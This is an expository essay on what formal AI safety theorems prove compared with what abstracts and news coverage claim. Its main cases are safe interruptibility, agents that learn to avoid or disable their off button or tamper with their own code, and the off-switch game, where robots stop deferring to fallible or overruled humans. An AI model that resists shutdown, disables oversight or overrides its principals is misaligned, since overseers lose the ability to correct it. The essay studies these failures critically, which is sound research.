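# What formal AI safety theorems prove and what their abstracts and press coverage claim

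## What a safety theorem states and how it reaches readers

A safety theorem is a proven mathematical statement about how an AI system will behave or what anyone can guarantee about it. According to their titles and abstracts, such theorems show that an agent will accept shutdown, that most goals favour seeking power, that nobody can contain a superintelligence, or that a neural network is robust to small changes in its input. Unlike an experimental result, a correct proof can't be overturned by later measurements. But it establishes only the exact statement of the theorem, which is about a mathematical object, while the title and the news story are about machines. Sometimes the mathematical object matches the machine well. Readers can check this only by reading the theorem itself, which takes less mathematics than they might expect.

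### A robot with three states

Most of these theorems are about an agent, which is anything that chooses actions in light of its situation. The standard model of one is the Markov decision process (MDP). The agent is always in one of several states; it picks an action, moves to a next state, and collects a number called the reward. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The next state can also be partly random, though not in the example below.)

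Take a warehouse robot whose supervisor has just asked it to switch off.

| State | Actions, and where they lead | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | wait (Ready), start work (Working), accept shutdown (Off) | 0 |
| Working | continue (Working), return (Ready) | 1 |
| Off | none; the robot stays in Off | 0 |

A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state. This robot has three options in Ready and two in Working, so it has six policies. Policies are compared by their total reward, usually with a discount for delay. Here, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Starting from Ready, the policy "start work, then continue" yields $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$. Shuttling between Ready and Working yields about 4.7, and waiting or accepting shutdown yields nothing. The optimal policy, the one with the highest total, is therefore to work forever and ignore the supervisor.

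The optimal policy depends on the rewards, not on a survival instinct. If the reward in Off is raised to 2 per step, the optimal policy is to shut down at once, for a total of 18. "Optimal" means only best according to the reward, which may not reflect what the owner wanted. A robot that learned its behaviour by training may also not have found the optimal policy.

### Reading a theorem

A small theorem about the robot is that if the Working reward is larger than the Off reward, then no optimal policy accepts shutdown, whatever the values of the three rewards. The proof is that a robot that accepts shutdown collects the Off reward at every later step, when it could have collected the larger Working reward at those steps by starting work and continuing.

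The statement has definitions (state, reward, optimal), an assumption (Working gives more reward than Off), a range (all reward values) and a conclusion. People quote the conclusion, but the problems are usually in the definitions, the assumption or the range.

Whether a mathematical statement is true can depend on how its terms are defined. One problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 741 on the website that collects them, involves the "density" of a set of numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that it takes up. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, while it remains open under a third. Checking definitions is slow even when a computer has checked the proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the files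 behind ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements introduced 218 custom definitions.

A theorem's assumptions may not hold for the real system, and it may be impossible for any system to satisfy them. If the assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, so the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of problems written for the proof checker Lean and found a problem whose conditions nothing could satisfy, so Lean accepted a trivial proof. Another problem omitted the original textbook exercise's condition that a space be finite-dimensional, and so covered more spaces than the exercise does. Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings, many of them on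 overlapping copies of the same problems, and 398 of the warnings came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong.

A theorem's scope depends on phrases such as "there exists", "for all", "most" and "in the limit". A "there exists" claim needs only one example, while a "for all" claim allows no exceptions. Whether a claim about "most" cases is true depends on how the cases are weighted. In the robot example, shutdown is optimal only if Off has the highest of the three rewards. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, this happens one time in three, so "for most rewards, the robot refuses shutdown" is true. If the Off reward comes from a higher range, the same statement can be false. An "in the limit" claim is an asymptotic guarantee, which is compatible with any behaviour over the first million years.

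Even the order of these words matters. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. Flyspeck bounded the density of a packing within a radius $r$ by $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, with a constant $c$ that could differ between packings, but the intended statement had one constant for all packings. The same mistake with a safety theorem would be to prove that every system behaves well after some date, which could differ between systems, and then report that a single date holds for all of them.

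### The linking assumption

The theorem about the robot is strictly about a table with three rows. Applying it to a machine in a warehouse requires a further premise, the linking assumption, that the machine resembles the table closely enough for the conclusion to hold for the machine too.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses a false alarm to show that software proved correct can still fail. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argues that proving the station's software correct would not have helped. Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, but engineers base both on the same model of the world. If that model omits the moon, the station will still raise the alarm, even if the proof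 is valid.

Kallel and El Louadi, drawing on the philosopher James Fetzer, say that trying to prove that the model fits the world leads to a regress, because a proof can only connect one formal object to another. To prove that the table matches the warehouse, one would first need a formal description of the warehouse, and then one would have to prove that this description matches the warehouse, which is the same problem again. At some point a person has to look at the warehouse and judge whether the description is right.

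Fetzer went further, claiming that program verification was impossible in principle. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, dismisses this claim by pointing to how well mathematics describes the physical world. His response seems right, though limited. The regress rules out a proof of the link but allows evidence for it, and for some systems the evidence is very good. Smith prefers long experience with a system in the place where people will use it. On this view, a simulation is a weaker test because programmers also build the simulator from a model.

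Evidence can also weaken the link between a theorem and real systems. Classical learning theory assumes that training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about large language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), the text that companies gather from the web does not fit this assumption. The classical theorems remain true, but they apply less directly to the systems that people now build.

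### A pump that is provably safe

Suppose a company makes an automatic insulin pump. Its engineers define a controller as *safe* if it never delivers more insulin in an hour than the patient's prescribed maximum. They then prove that their controller is certain to be safe for every patient, sensor reading and hour of operation, including the first.

An insulin pump controller that never delivers any insulin provably never exceeds the maximum dose, because zero is not above any maximum. A patient with type 1 diabetes who depends on that pump will die.

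The mathematics is correct, but the definition covers only one of the two ways a pump can kill, which is by overdose. The pump is invented, but computer scientists know the pattern well. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The paper's test set includes 182 defective cases in the verification language Dafny. In each case the formal specification disagrees with the English requirement, and the verifier passes all 182. Cases had to pass the verifier to be included, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice, but it does mean that a pass is no evidence against this kind of error.

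One can patch the definition, for example by adding a minimum dose, but Smith is pessimistic about where such patching leads. In one of the essay's examples, a program meant to split a number into two factors receives 14 and returns 1 and 14, which its specification allows. After the programmer forbids 1 as an answer, the specification still allows −1 and −14. A refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, power use, price and volume does not rule out a cool plastic bag.

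If the engineers had called their property "dose-capped" instead of "safe", the name would have misled nobody. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use "suggestive definition" for a technical term like this, whose everyday meaning implies claims without any argument for them.

### From theorem to headline

A theorem typically reaches the public after several rewrites. The full statement is in the body of the paper. The author checklist used by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which appears in completed form in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), requires authors to state or reference all assumptions in the statement of any theorem. The abstract shortens that statement to a sentence, and the title shortens it to a phrase. A press officer rewrites the abstract for people who will not read it, an editor adds a headline, and the writer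 of a policy document may cite the paper for a claim taken from any of these versions.

Qualifications can be lost at every step from theorem to headline. Definitions are probably lost most easily, because the defined word remains and looks like ordinary English. For example, a press release may say "safe" but leave out the clause about maximum doses. Titles have no room for assumptions, "most" and "in the limit" become "will", and the headline may also omit that the result is about a model. Research on translating English into formal mathematics suggests what errors to look for. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists omitted assumptions, altered quantifiers, reversed implications, and conclusions that are stronger or weaker than the original. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested a basic check of whether a formal statement is well formed, which press releases do not go through.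 The check caught only 41.2% of the statements whose meaning had changed.

All of this can happen without anyone saying anything false. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a machine-checked proof of Erdős problem 124. A Harmonic mathematician described the formal statement as faithful to the conjecture on Thomas Bloom's website, if anything a little stronger, and the magazine Mindplex reported the result in *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive, gives the missing context. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct but explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, not the harder one from the original paper. Terence Tao added that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made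 the easier version a consequence of a known result. Bloom's explanation appeared only about three hours after the news reached the forum, but it depended on someone who knew the problem's history.

In a newer case, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in early December 2026, together with a machine-checked proof of one counterexample. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, so a headline saying it has been refuted matches the checked theorem. The papers also state that infinitely many such counterexamples exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) rightly distinguishes this broader claim from the machine-checked one.

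A paper can extend its claims beyond its theorems before any journalist covers it. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) uses theorems about systems that can approximate any function to judge whole research programmes. It calls interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, "self-defeating". It connects the theorems to constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, only by asserting that following a complex constitution requires universal approximation. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". Conclusions this broad depend on the assumptions that connect them to the theorems at least as much as on the proofs.

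*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) tabulates several dozen results, with a column for whether anyone has proved them. Some entries in that column do include conditions, such as "under perfect information and infinite speed", but many contain only a "Y". A policy adviser who copies the column without the notes will have a list of things that seem mathematically impossible under any conditions. Lipton and Steinhardt see a similar harm in fairness research, where words like "opportunity" and "discrimination" refer to simple statistics and policymakers are misled about how easy it is to build ethics into software.

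### Three faults

People who object to a safety theorem often say that the proof is flawed, and they can mean quite different things by it.

The proof may simply be wrong. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, included a theorem that the method converges, and other researchers later found an error in the proof. But the same theorem also illustrates irrelevance. It covered only convex problems, in which any low point is the lowest, and the paper was about problems that are not convex. Lipton and Steinhardt, who discuss the case, suggest that the theorem was perhaps unnecessary there; a corrected proof would not have changed that. (Steinhardt admits to having put a theorem of limited relevance into an earlier paper too.)

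Overstatement is different because the proof is correct and the theorem does bear on the question. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given the same weight. This limits what learning can do without assumptions. Researchers commonly cite the theorem to excuse methods that have no guarantee, but it does not rule out methods that have one, because actual problems are not a uniform sample of the possible ones.

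A wrong proof needs a repair or a retraction. If the abstract overstates a theorem, a new sentence there may be enough. No work on the proof will make an irrelevant theorem relevant. Machine checking has had recent success, but it addresses only wrong proofs, so readers still have to judge whether a theorem is relevant and whether it is overstated.

For any theorem, readers need to know what the authors proved, under which assumptions, what they and others claimed, and who noticed any difference between the proof and the claims. If the authors noticed, the qualification is probably somewhere in the paper but was left out of the abstract or press coverage. If a critic noticed only several years later, everyone who relied on the result in the meantime relied on a claim that nobody had proved.

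## Safely interruptible agents and the "kill switch" headlines of 2016

In June 2016 several news sites reported that Google was working on a "kill switch" for dangerous artificial intelligence. The reports were about *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a theoretical paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper proves that some learning algorithms will in the long run behave as if nobody would ever interrupt them again, however often people have interrupted them before. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent already has a switch and study what the agent learns when people use it, but they do not design the switch itself.

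### Why interruptions teach the wrong lesson

The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. Its main example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to the owner. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so the robot earns nothing. An attempt to carry in a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the person did not intend.

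*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a more worrying version, in which a robot trying random actions happens to block the way to its stop button. Because nobody can stop the robot, that trial lasts longer and earns more reward. The robot may then favour actions that block the button, even if it has no concept of a button.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and not as an event in the world that the agent is learning about. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

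- The initiation function $I$ looks at everything that has happened so far and gives a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal or the robot is about to roll off a cliff.
- The probability $\theta_t$ is an upper limit on how often an interruption takes effect at step $t$.
- The interruption policy takes control during an interruption. It might stop all motion or make the robot step back from the cliff.

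At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability $\theta_t \cdot I$ and its own policy the rest of the time.

$\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability that somebody presses it. An agent that always obeyed in some situation would never learn where its other actions there lead. Its estimates for that situation could stay too low forever, and it might avoid the situation as a result. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button sometimes fail, but require $\theta_t$ to approach 1 over time.

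They then define "safely interruptible". Let the agent run, with interruptions, up to step $t$, and suppose that the interruptions stop there. Write $V_t$ for the total discounted reward that the agent's own policy would collect from that point on, and $V^*_t$ for the most that any policy could collect from the same point. The agent's policy is strongly safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ approaching 1 for which

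$$V^*_t - V_t \to 0$$

with probability 1. It is weakly safely interruptible if only the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

This definition is a condition on reward and doesn't mention a button, a shutdown or any harm. An agent that smashes its button because the button stands on the shortest route to the boxes can satisfy it, as long as the reward function attaches no value to the button. Orseau and Armstrong exclude such cases by assuming that the operator "has designed a correct reward function for the task". (The off-switch game, a model in which the machine is unsure what people want, doesn't make that assumption.) "Safely interruptible" is therefore a suggestive definition in Lipton and Steinhardt's sense, although a milder one than the insulin pump's, since an agent that learns nothing from interruptions has one property that a safe agent would need.

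### An agent that earns more by keeping away

The paper's Theorem 8 shows that an agent which simply maximises its reward, interruptions included, isn't good enough. The proof uses a world of two states and a discount of 0.5 per step.

In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, action *a* gives 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take *b*, which gives 0. Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, for a total discounted reward of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.

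If the interruption in state 2 succeeds at least half the time, the second payment, worth 0.5 after discounting, falls to at most 0.25 on average. All later payments together are worth at most 0.5, so always taking *a* yields less than $1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$. Always taking *b* in state 1 yields $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and the agent is never interrupted.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually gets will choose *b* and stay out of state 2 forever, which avoids the button without touching it. This agent fails even the weak version of the definition, because at every step its policy has a value of 1.8 when 2 was available, and the gap never shrinks.

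The safely interruptible agent takes *a* and ends up with less than 1.75. Safe interruptibility makes the agent do worse because the agent acts on the false assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

### Two learning algorithms and a small repair

Orseau and Armstrong apply the definition to Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, and Sarsa by the action that the agent really takes there:

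| Algorithm | Target for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ |
| Sarsa | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$ |

In the two-state world, Q-learning's estimates in state 1 converge to $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ for *a* and $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for *b*, so it selects *a*. The forced action in state 2 doesn't lower the estimate for *a*, because the update uses the best action there. Sarsa's update uses the forced action, so as $\theta_t$ approaches 1, its estimate for *a* can be no higher than $1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5$. This is less than the 1.8 from staying put, so Sarsa learns to avoid state 2.

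Theorem 14 states that Q-learning is strongly safely interruptible without modification, and Theorem 15 states that Sarsa is not even weakly safely interruptible. Theorem 17 shows that a variant called Safe Sarsa has the strong property. Safe Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by an interruption. The abstract accurately describes Q-learning as already having the property and Sarsa as needing only an easy change. Even so, two specialists, Riedl and Harrison, mistakenly wrote a year later that the technique modifies Q-learning.

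### What the proofs need

Theorems 14 and 17 hold for a Markov decision process with finitely many states, bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. Those conditions are routine in this field, but the theorems also require two that are more questionable.

The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, even while people keep interrupting it. This limits how fast $\theta_t$, the probability that the agent obeys the button at step $t$, can rise. One schedule for which the proofs work is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c \le 1$. With $c = 1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of button presses after a million steps, and needs roughly $10^{43}$ steps to get below 1%. With $c = 0.01$, the figure after a million steps is 0.07%, but exploration is slower, and the button is still not fully reliable at any finite time. Orseau and Armstrong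 list a faster schedule as an open question. The guarantee about learning is also asymptotic, so it gives no time by which the bias from interruptions must have faded.

The other condition is that the process is "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. Mathematicians need such a condition because an agent can't explore a world in which one wrong move closes off part of it. But the abstract opens with the danger that an agent will learn to avoid interruptions, "for example by disabling the red button". If an agent can disable its button permanently, it can't get from a state with a broken button back to one with a working button, so the process is not communicating and Theorems 14 and 17 do not apply.

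The theorems do apply if somebody always repairs the button, but because the agent never stops exploring, it will keep disabling the button from time to time. The theorems rule out interruptions giving it a lasting reason to do so more often. That guarantee is useful for a floor-cleaning robot, but it offers little reassurance where disabling the button once could lead to serious harm.

For the same reason, the theorems cover a switch that pauses an agent but not a "kill switch" that shuts it down permanently. The robot with three states in the previous section had a state called Off with no way out, so it is not communicating either. In their conclusion, Orseau and Armstrong recommend safe interruptibility for a misbehaving robot that "may lead to irreversible consequences", even though the theorems hold only where every state remains reachable.

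### The universal agent

Orseau and Armstrong concede that Q-learning and Sarsa "require strong assumptions", then turn to a much more powerful agent that no computer could run, based on earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. This agent goes through a list of all computable deterministic models of the world, picks the first that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that model, with occasional bursts of random actions for exploration. Theorem 18 states that a version of the agent with two modifications, one of which makes the random bursts more frequent, is weakly safely interruptible in every computable deterministic environment, with $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$.

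This result drops the communicating condition, so it appears to solve the problem of the broken button. But it covers only deterministic environments, where the same action after the same history always has the same result, which excludes a warehouse where rain falls at random. The guarantee is also the weak one, which constrains only the average. An agent that lapsed at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever would satisfy it, because the share of steps with lapses would go to zero, even though the agent would lapse 1,000 times in the first million steps.

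A subtler problem is how the definition handles irreversible mistakes. It compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current situation. This is sensible in learning theory, since otherwise one early blunder would disqualify every possible learner. But if the agent always has an available action that permanently destroys the button, it will eventually take that action, because the random bursts never end. From then on, the definition compares it with the best policy in a world without a button. The agent can do perfectly well by that standard, so Theorem 18 remains true of an agent that has destroyed its own off switch.

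One sentence in the paper's introduction goes too far. Orseau and Armstrong mention the concern of Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown would reduce its reward. They offer a modified universal agent as a "counter-example", writing that it "will not try to prevent a human operator" from repeatedly imposing a worse policy on it. On the most charitable reading, this means the agent never plans to stop the operator *in order to* avoid interruption, since it plans as if there will be none. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the button will stay intact, or that a real superintelligence would plan this way.

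Yudkowsky (2017) presses the second point in *Interruptibility*, arguing that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an AI that foresees being switched off and needs to keep running to reach its goals. This objection fits Q-learning better than the universal agent, which looks ahead. Yudkowsky also objects that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it, and this applies to both. The problem can't come up in the formal model, because the interruption scheme is part of the agent and not part of the world the agent acts on. But a real machine's code is stored on a disk, which is part of the world. The superintelligence claim therefore needs the linking assumption that the machine can't or won't tamper with its code, and nobody has proved that.

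### From the abstract to the apocalypse

The abstract is mostly careful. It "explores a way to make sure" that an agent will not learn to prevent or seek interruptions, and it describes the universal agent as "uncomputable" and its environments as "(deterministic)". But it omits that the guarantees hold only in the limit, that the universal agent's guarantee covers only averages, and that the other theorems exclude irreversible actions. It also includes the image of a human operator pressing "the big red button".

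Two institutions linked to Armstrong announced the paper, with different degrees of care. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, described interruptibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. The announcement distinguished interventions in what an agent does, which the paper covers, from changes to an agent's goals, which an earlier proposal had addressed.

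The Future of Humanity Institute described the result more loosely in its announcement. It said the method ensures that agents "do not take steps to avoid or manipulate the interruptions", without mentioning a limit, and it left the words "uncomputable" and "deterministic" out of its description of the universal agent. It quoted Armstrong as saying that interruptibility, together with corrigibility, lets people change an agent's values without the agent resisting, which blurs the distinction that MIRI had drawn. But its examples were sober, such as a Mars rover that engineers keep resetting while they train it on Earth, and it did not mention an uprising or superintelligence.

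The press added both. Newsweek began with Bostrom's warnings and concluded that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". It also joined a sentence about a misbehaving robot from the paper's conclusion to one from the abstract that begins "If such an agent". This made "such an agent" seem to mean the misbehaving robot, when the abstract means any ordinary learner that doesn't always act optimally. TechRadar's *Don't panic* jokingly promised a switch for "super intelligent systems". ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described the work as an attempt to stop robots dominating humanity. Myers (2016), writing for the World Economic Forum, mentioned science fiction about robots taking control and added that DeepMind "certainly thinks there's a risk".

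Some of these articles were wrong about the mechanism as well as the stakes. According to ITPro, the method fools an agent into shutting down by making it expect a reward for doing so. Such an agent would seek out interruptions, one of the two things Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent. Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch* is mostly accurate. It retells the warehouse example and explains that the agent should act as if the interruption will never happen again. But it concludes that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what", whereas in the theorems the button is deliberately made to fail some of the time and the shutdown is never permanent.

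Press coverage included some of the paper's limits. Orseau and Armstrong end the paper with limits that they leave for future work. They write that it is unclear whether every algorithm can acquire the property, and that interruptions an agent knows about in advance, such as one every night at 2 a.m., may need "a completely different solution". TechRadar reported the difficulty with scheduled interruptions, and ITPro reported that only some algorithms qualify. None of these articles mentioned the communicating condition, which is in a list of technical assumptions halfway through the paper.

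### The correction, and what happens with two agents

The clearest correction from other researchers was *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), presented at the conference now called NeurIPS. It cites Newsweek, Wired ("could prevent an AI uprising") and Business Insider, and calls the "big red button" description "misleading". The researchers write that installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge" and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. They were right about the 2016 paper, but their remark about the switch is less true now. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull", since large AI systems now run across many computers.

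They also found that the 2016 result does not carry over to several agents that learn side by side. In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam stops braking. The controls in Adam's car still work, and a safely interruptible algorithm in each car would not have prevented this.

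The proof uses a simpler case in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions push one agent towards 0 and the other towards 1. Each agent sees only its own choice, so when the other agent is interrupted more often, it can detect only that its choice is rewarded less often. What it learns therefore depends on the interruptions, even though both agents use Q-learning, which is safely interruptible when a single agent uses it.

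El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem goes away if every agent can observe all the actions, or if the agents receive a signal when an interruption has happened and discard those steps. They also prove that discarding the steps introduces no bias in their model of interruptions, although Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories was likely to do so. The property in the later paper is weaker than Orseau and Armstrong's, because it requires only that interruptions have no influence on any single learning step, not that the agents end up behaving optimally. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that where several stable outcomes are possible, interruptions can still push the agents towards one of them. Their abstract matches the theorems and reports both the positive results and the failure for independent learners.

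### Whose exaggeration was it?

Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, note that the 2016 paper was hailed as a way to save the world "despite not claiming to do such a thing". They add that the idea of a big red button "naturally invited" thoughts of a last-ditch measure against catastrophe. Both observations seem fair, so the blame probably lies partly with the people who overstated the paper and partly with the button image.

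Journalists introduced most of the differences between the theorem and the headlines. "Safely Interruptible Agents" does not contain the claims that the work will rescue humanity, that the switch always works or that the agent is rewarded for shutting down, and its abstract gives no grounds for them. The idea that the work is about superintelligence, however, comes from the paper's introduction, which presents a theorem about an uncomputable agent as a counterexample to Bostrom's worry. A journalist who took that sentence at face value was trusting the authors on a point the mathematics doesn't support.

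"Safely Interruptible Agents" also opens its abstract with the example of a disabled button, although Theorems 14 and 17 do not cover permanent disabling. This fault is more serious for technical readers, who would discount a story about saving the world but have no reason to doubt the abstract's own example. Adding "in the limit, in worlds without irreversible actions" to the claim about Q-learning and Sarsa would have fixed most of the problem. It probably would not have changed the headlines, since TechRadar and ITPro both mentioned a limitation but still ran headlines about the kill switch and the big red button.

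## The off-switch game and the claim that uncertain machines defer to people

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had already given the agent a correct reward function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) assumes instead that people can't write down exactly what they want, so a robot has to work from a guess. It proves that, under certain conditions, a robot that knows it is guessing will let a person switch it off. Russell has since used the theorem to argue for AI that is "provably beneficial", which is a much larger claim.

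### What asking is worth

The game has one robot, one human and one plan, which is worth some amount $U$ to the human. The human acts as if she knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan without asking the human, for a payoff of $U$. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximize the human's payoff.

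Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. It assigns a 90% probability to the papers being junk, in which case throwing them away is worth +10, and a 10% probability to the owner needing one of them, in which case it is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Papers are junk (0.9) | Owner needs one (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 9 |
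| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is best because the owner stops the robot only when the plan would hurt her. In general, a rational human allows the plan if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. A robot that doesn't ask can only act if the plan looks good on average and switch itself off if it doesn't. The gain from waiting is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

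The gain from asking is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as both $E[U]$ and 0. If the robot thinks that $U$ might be positive and might be negative, the gain is strictly positive. This is the paper's Theorem 1, and it holds even for a very confident robot. A robot that was 99.9% sure about the papers would still gain by asking, but only 0.02.

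The robot values the off switch only because the human's decision whether to press it reveals information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that lightning might disable. Lightning is equally likely to strike whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so the robot gains nothing by exposing itself to it.

### An owner who makes mistakes

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, whether or not the papers are junk, asking is worth

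$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-p) - 0.1 \times 20 \times p = 9 - 11p$$

This beats the 7 from acting alone only when $p$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the owner errs more often than that, the machine gets rid of her papers without asking her.

The error rate at which the robot stops asking also falls as it learns more about her. When the robot is 99% confident that the papers are junk, an error rate of 2% is enough for it to stop asking, and at 99.9% confidence, 0.2% is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot that is certain will stop asking if there is any chance of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains the same result for a slightly different model of human error. A robot that keeps learning will therefore eventually stop asking, unless people's error rate falls as fast as its uncertainty.

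None of this embarrasses the original paper, which has a whole section on humans who err. Its example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the authors think it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch. They give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

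Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows a plan worth $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left-hand term is large when the robot is unsure of $U$ and her decisions track it. The right-hand term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the robot at random.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) called the original normal distribution and model of human error unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and errors. I think the original error model is also suspiciously generous, because it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise.

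 People also make mistakes about important things, especially when someone is deceiving them.

Designers can't fix the threshold by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could lock the door and read the papers itself, it might do that first. Reading would be worth 9 if it gave perfect information, which is as much as asking an owner who never errs and more than asking one who does.

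### Uncertain between two wrong answers

A robot can be uncertain among several possibilities when none of them is true. Carey (2017) built a game around this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a person wants while helping her. In Carey's game, a safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which.

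Carey then supposes a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is rightly unsure which, but both are more than 1, so nothing the human says can change its choice. In 5% of all cases the robot takes the risky action when it is actually worth −50, an average loss of 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she is better off without the robot. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

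Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this robot, because the proof assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct given what it knows. If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, for an average of 0.9. But a robot that can avoid the situations in which the command works will do so, and the problem returns. Carey also tried compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down. That worked when avoiding the button slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when avoiding the button slightly increased it.

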